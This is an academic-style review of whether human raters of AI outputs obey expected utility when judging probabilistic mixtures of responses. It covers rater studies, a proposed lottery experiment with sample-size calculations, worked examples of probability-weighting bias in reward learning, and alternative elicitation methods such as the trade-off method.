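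Training may also make raters differ from the people who use the model. If users strongly dislike any chance of a harmful reply, but raters have learned to weigh such a reply in proportion to its probability, the raters' answers no longer represent the users on this point. The developer would need a separate reason to prefer the trained judgement, and should keep the raters' original answers so that others can see how much the training changed them.

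## Studies of people who rate AI outputs, and the test that is missing

In the experiments on explaining violations, people mostly chose between sums of money. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have asked people to choose between mixtures of AI responses with stated probabilities, although Whitfill and Slocum named lottery choices as future work in 2025. A few studies come close to this test, and others show how far raters' answers could be trusted in it.

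### Judging whole systems from samples

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, treat a text generator as a lottery over its possible outputs. They note that ranking generators by average rating assumes that raters obey expected utility, and describe how independence could fail. Suppose a rater prefers one system to another, and neither ever produces offensive text. If a developer adds the same chance of offensive text to both, the rater may consider both unusable and stop caring which is better. A rater with zero tolerance for one kind of harm behaves the same way. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky didn't test this example on raters.

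Ethayarajh and Jurafsky tested an alternative to rating each output. They gave 90 online workers five story prompts, each with stories by four sizes of GPT-3 and by a human. The workers rated every story from 1 to 5, and also estimated the chance that one system was a better writer than another. Earlier research had led the researchers to expect five results, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. All five appeared in the workers' estimates, but only two appeared in their average ratings.

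So people's judgment of a mixture as a whole can differ from the average of their ratings. Attitudes to risk may not be the reason, because a five-point scale hides small differences in quality. The workers also weren't shown any probabilities. Five samples from the 95-to-5 mixture contain no harmful reply 77% of the time, so this method would miss most rare failures. In a similar experiment with images, people who saw only one image from each system were surprisingly sure which system was better. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suspect that these people failed to imagine how much a system's output varies.

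### Risk in money and risk in advice

A developer may not be able to predict which text raters will prefer from their attitudes to risk with money. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had 254 people choose between sure amounts and chances of winning $10, with real bonuses for some of them. The same people described two risky decisions from their own lives, such as a change of career, and compared replies from a relatively bold model, Grok 4.20, and a relatively cautious one, GPT 5.6 Terra. Participants' answers to a survey about risk-taking predicted which replies they preferred, but their lottery choices did not.

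Raters could see both replies, so the risk lay in following the advice, not in which reply a user would get. Three small lotteries also measure a person's attitude to risk only roughly, so a weak link would be easy to miss. Even so, the result is a reason not to correct someone's ratings of text with a probability curve estimated from their choices over money.

Two other recent papers are related, but neither tests whether people who rate AI outputs obey expected utility over mixtures of responses. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) uses suitable questions (common ratio and common consequence), but to study how well AI agents learn people's preferences from their choices. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences over robot actions with uncertain results, but it uses simulated users and leaves tests on people to future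 work.

### What raters would pay for a better reply

Whitfill and Slocum tried to measure directly how much better one reply is than another. Five labellers made over 25,000 judgements, stating the most they would pay to get the better of two replies instead of the worse one. The payments were hypothetical, and some judgements used a reference improvement as the unit instead of money. The judgements took only about 6–10% longer than simply choosing the better reply.

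The answers look sensible. One labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error code with an actual list of data structures at 6.34, while a comparison between two accurate explanations of "nuclear family" got 0.13. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared comparisons. A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone, so the payments contain information that the choices don't.

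Whitfill and Slocum also note that the payments cluster more tightly than a logistic distribution, and count this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. That argument is weak because the Bradley-Terry formula describes the noise when people judge one pair repeatedly, and it allows the differences between pairs to have any distribution.

Whitfill and Slocum's most relevant experiment used models that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could compare the models as wholes. In 401 cases, they checked whether two training methods would favour the model that the labeller preferred. The method that used payments did so in 90.3% of cases, and the ordinary method, which used only the winner on each prompt, in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where the payment method was right in 44 and the ordinary one in 16. A tie counted as right for both methods, so these figures imply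 that 12 of the 48 cases were ties and that, in the other 36, the payment method was right in 32 and the ordinary one in 4.

This is good evidence that people add up improvements across prompts roughly as a reward model does. A large improvement on one prompt can outweigh two small losses on others, and the payments reflect that. However, the same labellers set the payments and judged the models, so some may have favoured the model with the larger total.

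The experiment doesn't test how people respond to stated odds, because labellers compared one model with the other and only the optimiser worked with mixtures of the two. Someone who gives a 5% chance too much weight could still add up three certain improvements correctly. Payments also measure utility only if each extra dollar matters equally to the labeller, which is plausible when the payment concerns a clumsy sentence but less so when it concerns a dangerous dose of medicine.

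Whitfill and Slocum then trained language models on both kinds of data. With simulated raters whose exact utility differences were known, training on those differences raised the average reward by 50% over training on choices alone. With the real payments, the two models did almost equally well when every comparison counted the same. The model trained on payments scored 51.6% and the model trained on choices scored 51.1%. Weighting each comparison by its payment widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The model trained on payments did worse on comparisons that were mainly about style, as one would expect if it prioritized more important differences.

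### Labels for the strength of a preference

Many rating interfaces already have raters mark whether a reply is "slightly" or "much" better, which is easier than asking for payments. *ResponseRank* tested whether such labels improve a reward model, using a dataset with four annotators per comparison. Adding the stated strengths raised the score on a standard benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Measuring strength by how much the four annotators agreed raised it by 3.0 points. But annotators also agree when a flaw is obvious but trivial, so this measure has the same weakness as the noise scale. A better benchmark score doesn't make it suitable for valuing mixtures.

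The labels may also mean different things to different groups. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons on a six-step scale. Annotators managed by one company mostly gave firm judgements, while those managed by another more often chose "slightly better". The prompts also differed, so the companies' instructions may be only part of the reason. Agreement in the final dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but the researchers calculated it after removing outlying answers and comparisons with large disagreements. Even with perfect agreement, a developer couldn't learn from a "much better" label whether one step in quality is 9 or 19 times as large as another.

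### How often raters repeat a choice

Before testing mixtures, it helps to know how consistently people choose between single replies. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, and ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of these comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first rated a reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had rated it "slightly better", but this difference could be due to chance because there were so few comparisons. Some of the other results may have been ties rather than reversals, because the scale included "about the same".

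Ignoring ties, suppose a rater picks the reply they like better with probability q, independently each time. Two answers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

and 68% agreement implies that q is 80%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. Now take a rater who prefers the steady reply to a mixture just as firmly, and make every probability ten times smaller by adding error messages. The difference falls to 0.139, and the rater chooses the steady reply only 53% of the time. One answer to the second question would reveal almost nothing about that rater.

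Repeating the questions helps only if raters don't just remember their first answers. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found that people can lose track of their choices very quickly. Fifty people picked the better of two replies and then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 cases, that page secretly showed the rejected reply instead, and people noticed only 9% of the time. Some may have noticed without complaining, and some explanations still matched the original choice, so part of the memory survived. The result makes perfect recall over several days unlikely, but it doesn't show that people had no preference.

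Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the labels made the smaller of two models only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at picking the preferred reply. But reversing about 16% halved the average difference between its scores, and reversing about 33% did the same for the larger model. Careless ratings can therefore distort the sizes of the differences, which matter for mixtures, while barely lowering accuracy, the usual check.

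Disagreement between people is a separate problem. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 18,750 ratings of single responses and 12,500 comparisons of pairs, with 25 people judging each item. The prompts were open-ended, and people often disagreed about which response was better. On some pairs, their answers split almost evenly across the options. No one rated the same item repeatedly, so the spread reflects differences in taste as well as carelessness. An experiment on mixtures should use responses that nearly everyone ranks in the same order.

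### What raters assume about the system

Raters may see risk in an outcome that is certain. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both videos, but in one it drove faster, making a manoeuvre that could go wrong if the car repeated it imperfectly, and in the other it drove more cautiously. Before seeing the pairs, one group of 46 people had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third had seen neither.

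People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed reliably from the third, and the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. Still, the result suggests that raters judge what a system might do next as well as what it did. If the same is true of text, a rater who distrusts AI may read "always gives the good reply" as "usually gives the good reply". Because no option would then seem certain, that rater would show no certainty effect.

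*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing the wording of the question can also shift people's preferences. In an experiment with chance outcomes, they shifted towards a different model of preference from the one the researchers intended. Researchers testing mixtures should therefore use identical wording throughout and tell raters explicitly that the odds are fixed.

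### The missing experiment

The experiment could start with an everyday question, such as how to remove a wine stain, and three replies. The excellent reply explains a method that works fully, the good reply explains one that works fairly well, and the fallback reply says that the service can't answer at the moment. Raters first compare each pair of replies several times. The researchers should decide in advance to exclude anyone who doesn't consistently rank the excellent reply above the good one and the good one above the fallback.

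Raters then choose between two systems. The steady system always gives the good reply. The ambitious system gives the excellent reply 80% of the time, but otherwise runs out of time and sends the fallback message. This gives raters an ordinary reason for the risk, so the choice doesn't seem odd. They make the choice in four situations:

| Situation | Steady system | Ambitious system |
|---|---|---|
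| Full launch | Good 100% | Excellent 80%, fallback 20% |
| Trial on a tenth of users | Good 100% | Good 90%, excellent 8%, fallback 2% |
| Overload, odds multiplied out | Good 10%, fallback 90% | Excellent 8%, fallback 92% |
| Overload, two stages | 90% of users get the fallback; the rest get the good reply | 90% of users get the fallback; the rest get the excellent reply with an 80% chance |

The full launch and the multiplied-out overload form a common ratio pair, because the overload divides both chances of a useful reply by ten. The trial and the multiplied-out overload form a common consequence pair, because both options have a 90% chance of the good reply in the trial, and the overload replaces it with a 90% chance of the fallback. Under expected utility, a rater who isn't indifferent prefers the same system in all four situations.

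Bradley-Terry noise affects the two pairs differently. The difference in expected utility between the systems is ten times smaller in the overload than in the full launch, so the common ratio pair needs the strong test, which compares majorities. The difference is the same in the trial as in the overload, so the same share of raters should choose the steady system in both, and simply comparing shares is fair for this pair.

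The quality of the good reply determines whether the experiment can detect anything. If the fallback is worth 0 and the excellent reply 1, a rater who obeys expected utility chooses the steady system in every situation when the good reply is worth more than 0.80. On Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, an 80% chance counts as 0.607, so a rater who follows the curve chooses the steady system in the full launch when the good reply is worth more than about 0.61. In the overload, 10% counts as 0.186 and 8% as 0.167, which raises the threshold to 0.90. In the trial, the threshold is about 0.56.

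Someone who follows the curve and values the good reply at 0.7 would choose the steady system for the full launch and the trial, but the ambitious one in the overload. If they valued the good reply at 0.95, they would choose the steady system in all three cases, just as someone who obeys expected utility would. Researchers should therefore use several questions with good replies of different quality, and choose them in a pilot with other people. If they used the same raters' early answers to choose the questions, they would partly be selecting for chance errors.

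Each rater should work with one set of replies and see each of the four situations 11 times, making 44 choices. The researchers should spread these over two sessions a few days apart, reword the replies lightly and vary which system appears on the left. Real stakes are hard to arrange because a rater who has read the excellent reply already has it, unlike a gambler who has seen a prize but not yet won it.

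### How many raters it needs

For the strong test, each rater counts once per situation, for whichever system they chose more often. Suppose 60% of raters favour one system. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number needed is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

These must be 194 different people, because repeated answers from one person aren't independent evidence about the group. Detecting a majority of 55% would require 783 people.

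Sixty percent is a realistic target. If every rater followed the Bradley-Terry formula and chose the steady system 80% of the time at full launch, each would choose it 53% of the time in the overload. With 11 repeats, about 59% of raters would then choose it most of the time.

To show a reversal, the experiment must establish a majority in each of two situations. If each majority is 60% and the two results are independent, 194 raters give about a 64% chance of establishing both. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 254 raters. Some people will also fail the checks. Dandekar and colleagues kept only 146 of their 259 participants, and at that rate the researchers would need to recruit about 450 people to keep 254. If each person took 45 minutes and earned the $18 an hour that Fish and colleagues paid on average, the raters would cost about $6,000.

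We can also test each rater separately with the same data, using the earlier rule that requires a 9-out-of-11 majority in both situations. Among 254 raters who obey expected utility, at most about 8 would meet the rule through noise on average, so 15 or more would be hard to explain by chance. But the rule misses many real violations. A rater who truly reverses and is 80% consistent in both situations would meet it only 38% of the time.

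### What each result would mean

The most informative patterns of majorities are these:

| Full launch | Trial | Overload, multiplied out | Overload, two stages | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Steady | Steady | Expected utility fits these choices |
| Steady | Steady | Ambitious | Steady | Raters ignore the shared failures when they can see them separately, but don't treat the two displays as equivalent |
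| Steady | Steady | Ambitious | Ambitious | Shared failures change the preference itself, contrary to independence |
| Steady | Ambitious | Ambitious | Either | Raters like a small share of the gamble but not the whole of it |

If a majority chose the ambitious system in all four situations, that would fit expected utility as well as the first row does. Either result would show only that some set of scores could represent the majority's choices, not that a reward model has the right scores. The test could also miss small violations. In the simplest version of the upside potential model that McGranaghan and colleagues proposed, the limits for the full launch, the trial and the multiplied-out overload all lie between 0.72 and 0.79, and few raters would therefore switch.

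The result in the second row would mean that the display is the main problem. A developer could then ask about rare outcomes in two stages and expect answers that satisfy independence. The third row would be the strongest evidence against averaging fixed scores, because the reversal would persist even when the shared failures were clearly described. In the fourth row, raters would approve a trial of a model that they would reject for full launch. Some might approve the trial because it provides information, so the instructions should say that nobody will learn anything from it.

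The group could also pass the strong test while many individuals fail the 9-out-of-11 rule, some in each direction. Averaged scores might then predict the majority's choice fairly well but misrepresent many individual raters.

None of this would show how raters treat dangerous replies, because a fallback message harms nobody. A second experiment could use a medical question and replace the steady and ambitious systems with the good reply and the 95-to-5 mixture, keeping the fallback as the shared outcome. It should also vary the chance of harm, for example from 5% to 1% and 0.1%. A rater who tolerates no risk of harm would refuse the mixture at every level and so appear consistent in the common ratio test.

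One more question would test Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example directly. Raters would choose between the excellent reply and the good one when each comes with the same 5% chance of getting the harmful one instead. They could also answer that the choice makes no difference.

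## What a reward learner infers when raters weight probabilities: calculation and simulation

If that experiment found that raters weight probabilities, a developer would want to know how much this distorts the scores. The same three replies can illustrate this, with the fallback message worth 0, the excellent reply worth 1, and a hypothetical rater who values the good reply at 0.60. This rater never makes careless mistakes and weights stated chances by Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve for gains, with its parameter of 0.61. The developer tries to learn the 0.60 by asking the rater about gambles. A reward learner, the program that turns answers into scores, then interprets the answers as if the rater obeyed expected utility.

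### One rater, several recorded values

The developer first asks the rater what probability p of getting the excellent reply, with the fallback otherwise, would make the gamble as good as getting the good reply for certain. The rater values the gamble at w(p) and the good reply at 0.60, so the answer solves w(p) = 0.60. Since w(0.79) = 0.599, the rater says about 79%. Under expected utility the gamble is worth p, so the learner records 0.79 for the good reply.

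Now the developer gives the good reply a chance of only 25%, with the fallback otherwise, and asks for the matching chance of the excellent reply. The rater values the 25% chance at

w(0.25) × 0.60 = 0.291 × 0.60 = 0.174

and w(q) = 0.174 when q is 8.75%. Under expected utility q should equal 0.25 times the value of the good reply, so the learner records 0.0875 / 0.25 = 0.35.

The rater's values were the same throughout. When the good reply is certain, the curve lowers only the gamble's weight, so the good reply looks better than it is. When both replies are unlikely, the weights fall much more slowly than the probabilities, so the excellent reply's probability can fall by almost two thirds before the reply loses its advantage.

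Other starting chances give other values:

| Chance of the good reply | 100% | 95% | 90% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching chance of the excellent reply | 79% | 60% | 51% | 34% | 19% | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Value the learner records | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

A rater who obeyed expected utility would produce 0.60 in every column. This rater produces it only when the chance is a little above 90%, and that match is a coincidence. Most of the fall happens close to certainty.

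The bias can also go the other way. Suppose the developer asks what chance of the excellent reply is as good as a coin toss between the good reply and the excellent one, instead of between the good reply and the fallback. The rater says 93.7%, and the learner records (0.937 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.87.

### A choice that depends on the question

Suppose the developer must choose between the steady system and the ambitious one. The steady system's average score is the value of the good reply, while the ambitious system's average score is its chance of giving the excellent reply.

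| Ambitious system's success rate | Choice at 0.79 | Choice at 0.35 | Choice at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Steady | Ambitious | Steady |
| 70% | Steady | Ambitious | Ambitious |

The two recorded values lead to different systems at any success rate between 35% and 79%. If 0.60 is the right value, each recorded value leads to the wrong system in one of these two cases.

Training with a KL penalty reduces the effect of the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose the three replies start out equally likely and β is 0.2. By the earlier formula for the best policy, the trained model gives the good reply 26% of the time if its score is 0.79, 12% if it is 0.60 and 4% if it is 0.35. The fallback stays below 1% in all three cases, so the error does little harm here. It does more harm when the only way to get the excellent reply more often is to accept more failures.

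If the weighting is a mistake in handling probabilities, the optimiser should use 0.60, but the learner does not recover that value from either question. If the weighting is part of what the rater wants, no single value fits the rater's choices, because they show the common ratio effect.

This bias arises when a developer uses gambles to measure how much better one reply is than another, or when the thing being rated has uncertain results. It doesn't affect labels in which a rater simply compares two finished replies, because those contain no probabilities to weight.

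### The same problem in older utility measurements

Decision analysts, who measure people's utilities to recommend medical treatments or investments, ran into this problem more than forty years ago. They commonly used two methods. In the probability method, a person states the chance of winning that makes a gamble as good as a given sure outcome. In the certainty method, the person states the sure outcome that is as good as a given gamble. Under expected utility, both methods should produce the same utility function.

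Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981), in *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, re-examined 28 published utility curves that other researchers had pooled. For outcomes below a person's target, 16 of the 17 curves from the certainty method were risk-seeking, while 9 of the 11 from the probability method were risk-averse. Above the target, the pattern reversed, with 13 of the 17 risk-averse and 8 of the 11 risk-seeking. The curves came from different studies of different people, so the method may not explain the whole contrast.

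Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, therefore used both methods on the same people. If someone says that a certain $40 is as good as a 50% chance of $100, they should answer 50% when later asked what chance of $100 is as good as a certain $40. All four experiments found serious inconsistencies. Probability weighting can't explain them, because a person would give 50% the same weight in both questions. Their preferred explanation is that people asked to name a chance treat the sure amount as already theirs, so losing the gamble feels like a loss and they demand better odds.

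In a later experiment, Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, assigned 136 students to adjust either probabilities or sure amounts. Students who adjusted sure amounts were close to risk neutral on average, and those who adjusted probabilities were three to four times as likely to show risk aversion.

Morrison (2000), in *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect*, chained the methods together. Twenty-eight students imagined an injury and stated the risk of death they would accept for a treatment that might cure it. They then named a condition that, if certain, would be as good as that treatment. A week later, they chose between the injury and the condition they had named, which should have been equally good. For permanent loss of the use of both arms and legs, 25 preferred the condition they had named, 3 called the two equal and nobody preferred the injury. So a correct probability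 curve would not be enough to make a learner's scores consistent.

*Lottery Equivalents* (McCord and de Neufville, 1986) is the closest parallel to the worked example. It points out that standard methods give utility functions that depend on the probabilities in the questions, and proposes comparing gambles with other gambles instead of with sure amounts. Its experiment supported this, but had only nine participants and used imaginary money.

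Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, ran a larger comparison with 65 economics students and two states of poor health. One question compared 24 years in poor health for certain with a gamble between 24 years in full health and immediate death. Another gave the years in poor health a chance of only 35%, with death otherwise. The median answers were:

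| | Chance of full health as good as poor health for certain | Chance of full health as good as a 35% chance of poor health | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milder condition | 68% | 17% | 0.68 and 0.49 |
| More severe condition | 57% | 13% | 0.57 and 0.37 |

The values differ in the same direction as 0.79 and 0.35 in the worked example, but by less. If the curve alone explained the 68%, the students would have answered about 9% in the other question, not 17%. Bleichrodt and colleagues likewise conclude that their participants overweighted small chances less than the 1992 estimates imply. They also asked three questions in which participants adjusted a number of years. If each year of life counts equally, the median answers for the milder condition give values from 0.46 to 0.79, depending on the method.

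### How far to trust the curve

Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, also found less distortion when both options were gambles. They showed 76 students a gamble between a small prize and a large one, then asked what chance of the large prize, with nothing otherwise, would be equally good. The answers changed nearly linearly with the odds of the first gamble, as expected utility requires, except when the small prize was at least 95% likely. In that range, about 40% of the students violated independence, in a way that contradicts the usual weighting curve. About 38% valued a certain small prize above a gamble whose worst outcome was that same prize. If raters behave like these students, the 25% question would recover a value close to 0.60, and only the question with a certain reply would mislead.

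Random answers alone can create a gap. Vieider (2016), in *Certainty preference, random choice, and loss aversion*, re-examined an experiment in Afghanistan by Michael Callen and colleagues. In each of two lists, participants compared a fixed alternative with a gamble offering a rising chance of 450 Afghanis, and switched to the gamble when the chance was high enough. The alternative was a certain 150 in one list and a coin toss between 150 and 450 in the other. On a scale where the utility of 450 is 1, the recorded utility of 150 was 0.62 in the list with the certain amount and 0.26 in the other.

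The weighting curve predicts the opposite order, as in the example where the shared alternative was the excellent reply. But a person who pays little attention and switches at 60% in both lists produces a value of 0.60 in one and (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20 in the other. In the analysis, 69% of participants switched at the same point in both lists. Vieider repeated the two lists in rural India, where 865 people playing for real money gave values of 0.53 and 0.33. Vieider then designed a new list in which random switching would produce a gap in the other direction, and the gap reversed.

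So a developer who saw 0.79 and 0.35 in real data couldn't conclude that the rater weights probabilities. The starting position of a slider could also matter, because *Bias in Utility Assessments* found that an explicit anchor can change both the size and the direction of the bias. The evidence that people overvalue an outcome when it is certain is stronger than the evidence that they undervalue it when both options are risky, so a result like 0.79 is more plausible in rating tasks than one like 0.35.

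### Simulated raters and a robot

The worked example has one unknown value and noise-free answers. Tung and colleagues simulated a harder problem, in which a robot moves among pedestrians and a learner infers five reward weights from noisy comparisons. The weights covered the robot's distance from people, how far it made them deviate, its progress, the smoothness of its path and its collisions. The robot could choose from seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. Tung and colleagues simulated each action 50 times in each scene to estimate its distribution of outcomes.

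Synthetic raters then chose between actions. Some maximised expected utility, while others followed prospect theory, either with parameters from Tversky and Kahneman or with stronger distortions. Tung and colleagues fitted two learners to the choices. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the reward weights, while the other assumed prospect theory and estimated its parameters as well. Both used the Bradley-Terry formula for noise. Tung and colleagues scored each learner by its regret in unseen scenes, which is the value lost by taking the learner's preferred action instead of the simulated rater's.

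| Simulated raters | Learner with lower regret | Explanation Tung and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Expected utility | The extra parameters make learning less efficient |
| Prospect theory, either version | Prospect theory | The simpler learner distorts the reward to explain attitudes to risk |

With prospect-theory raters, the richer learner's regret fell steadily as it received more comparisons, while the simpler learner's stayed higher. This is expected from the worked example, where a million more answers to the same question would only make the learner more certain of 0.79. But when the raters obeyed expected utility, the richer learner did worse than the simpler one, so a developer who adds a weighting curve as a precaution risks making the learner worse.

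The simulation used no human raters, so it can't show which case is closer to real raters. It also gave the richer learner ideal conditions, because the prospect-theory raters followed exactly the type of model that learner was fitting. Real raters might depart from expected utility in some other way, and then both learners would be wrong.

The simulation also does not isolate probability weighting. The prospect-theory raters counted losses 2.25 or 3 times as much as gains and had curved value functions, while the expected-utility learner assumed that value was a weighted sum of the five features. With a fixed reference point, a person can count losses more than gains and still obey expected utility, so some of the expected-utility learner's regret may come from assuming the wrong utility function. A third learner with a flexible utility function but undistorted probabilities would show how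 much of the regret comes from that assumption.

The simulation also covers only events with a stated chance of at least 2%, because each set has 50 runs. If a 2% event is the worst outcome and counts as a loss, the milder prospect-theory raters give it a weight of nearly 8%. A collision that happens once in a thousand runs would be missing from 95% of sets, and neither learner could learn about it from those sets.

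Even if a learner recovered the curve correctly, the developer would still have to decide what to maximise. This simulation measures regret against the rater's own choice, including the effect of distorted probabilities. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, show how to train a policy by that standard when the developer already knows the curves, and leave inferring them from human feedback to future work. They prove that the best policy by that standard may have to randomise.

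### Inconsistent labels and biased labels

Whether the usual accuracy check would reveal the problem depends on which questions the developer asks.

Suppose the rater who values the good reply at 0.60 makes nine choices between the good reply for certain and a gamble that gives the excellent reply with a chance of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The rater takes the good reply in the first seven cases and the gamble at 80% and 90%. A learner that scores the good reply at 0.79 predicts all nine choices. It would also predict nearly every new choice of this type, even though its score is too high by 0.19. The labels are consistent but biased. Hiring more raters who weight probabilities in the same way wouldn't remove the bias, and their close agreement would make the data look even better.

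Dividing every probability by four gives the good reply a 25% chance and the excellent one between 2.5% and 22.5%. The rater prefers the good reply in only three of these nine cases. A score of 0.35 predicts all nine choices, but no single score predicts more than 14 of the combined 18, because the labels contradict each other under expected utility. Accuracy therefore can't exceed 78%. The developer can see that something is wrong, but can't use accuracy to choose between scores of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.75, which all predict 14 choices.

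A careless rater could also limit the learner's accuracy to 78%. Repeating the questions would distinguish the two raters, since a careless rater's answers would change while this rater would give the same 18 answers every time. The learner's errors would also form a pattern. With a score of 0.79, all four wrong predictions are on questions with reduced chances, and each time the rater takes the excellent reply when the learner predicts the good one. Wu's experiment showed that accuracy is a weak indicator even of careless labels.

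The bias would cause errors when the developer used the scores on a different kind of choice. Suppose one system gives the good reply half the time, another gives the excellent reply 35% of the time, and both give the fallback otherwise. A learner that scored perfectly on the nine questions with a guaranteed reply values the first system at 0.5 × 0.79 = 0.395 and the second at 0.35, so it picks the first. But the rater actually values the good reply at 0.60, which makes the first system worth only 0.30, less than the second. The rater, weighting the probabilities as before, would also choose the second.

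## What reward learning can assume instead

A developer who doubts that raters obey expected utility has five main options. They can keep probabilities out of the questions, ask questions in which the distortion cancels, model the distortion, give up the single reward, or replace human raters with AI ones.

### Asking only about sure responses

Under the first option, raters judge finished replies, and the developer decides how to combine these judgements when a model gives different replies at different times. The developer assumes that people judge single replies well and combines their judgements by expected utility, whether or not raters would follow that rule themselves. The earlier argument about large deployments supports this rule, because adding up benefits and harms across users weights each reply by its probability.

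Ordinary RLHF already works roughly like this, but the rule needs scores that measure how much better one reply is than another. Without lotteries, that scale has to come from something else, usually how often raters choose each reply. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this can fail badly when raters differ. In its example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most users come from well-off families who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average. But 80% of raters choose the reply without it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores that reply higher by 1.39.

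Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks replies by their average chance of beating the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. If disagreement between raters has the same distribution for every reply, this ranking generally matches the ranking by average utility. Otherwise the two may differ, and no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data (Theorem 3.4). Fitting a model to numerical ratings by least squares recovers the average utility if the ratings measure utility on a scale that all raters share.

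Payments, like those Whitfill and Slocum collected, are one way to get such numbers. Another is to ask raters how many people would have to get an excellent reply instead of a good one to make up for one person getting the harmful reply instead of the good one. If the excellent, good and harmful replies have utilities of 2, 1 and −18, the answer is 19. Health economists call this kind of question a person trade-off. It involves no chance and measures exactly the ratio the optimiser needs. But it assumes that small benefits to many people can make up for a serious harm to one, which some raters will reject.

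The main drawback of this option is that the developer overrides the raters' attitudes to risk, even when a rater has thought carefully about a small chance of harm and still gives it extra weight. The experiments in which people reconsidered their violations don't show how often that would happen.

### Questions in which the distortion cancels

A developer who wants to measure utility with mixtures can at least make both options in each comparison gambles. This removes any special attraction of certainty but, as the previous section showed, not the rest of the weighting curve. The method works only if people treat probabilities almost linearly when no option is certain, as most of Andreoni and Sprenger's students did.

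Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed a method in 1996 that works for any weighting curve. Their trade-off method keeps the probabilities the same in every question and changes only the outcomes. Suppose the developer has a long series of replies to one prompt, ordered from barely useful to excellent. A rater compares two coin tosses:

- heads gives reply x₀, and tails gives a very basic reply R;
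- heads gives a better reply x₁, and tails gives the fallback message F.

The developer moves x₁ up or down the series until the rater finds the two tosses equally good. If w is the weight the rater gives to a 50% chance of the better outcome, then

w × u(x₁) + (1 − w) × u(F) = w × u(x₀) + (1 − w) × u(R)

and rearranging gives

u(x₁) − u(x₀) = ((1 − w) / w) × (u(R) − u(F))

The developer then repeats the question with x₁ in place of x₀ and finds a reply x₂. The right side hasn't changed, so the step from x₁ to x₂ is worth as much as the step from x₀ to x₁. The developer doesn't need to know w. An extra dislike of the fallback message also cancels if it is equally strong in every question, because that message appears on the same side each time.

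Suppose the fallback is worth 0, the basic reply 0.10, the starting reply 0.20, the good reply 0.60 and the excellent reply 1. A rater who obeys expected utility moves up in steps of 0.10, so it takes four steps to get from the starting reply to the good one and four more to reach the excellent one. For a rater who follows Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curve, w is 0.42 and each step is worth 0.138, so both distances are 2.9 steps. With either rater, the developer correctly concludes that the good reply is halfway in value between the starting reply and the excellent one.

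The method is easiest to use with money or years of life, which an experimenter can adjust by any amount. For text, someone has to write or generate a finely graded series of replies for each prompt. Errors can also build up because each answer becomes the starting point of the next question. And there may be no gradual series of replies between a correct dose of medicine and a dangerous one. Without one, developers can't use the method to compare a serious harm with ordinary differences in quality, which is the comparison they most need.

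A cheaper approach is to ask the standard questions and correct the answers afterwards. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto and Wakker suggested this in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (2001). When a person names the chance p that makes a gamble as good as a sure outcome, they record its utility as

w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + 2.25 × w⁻(1 − p))

instead of p. Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the 1992 curves for gains and losses, and 2.25 is Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of how much more losses count than gains. The formula assumes that people treat the sure outcome as already theirs, as Hershey and Schoemaker suggested. In their experiment, the correction removed the disagreement between the probability method and the certainty method.

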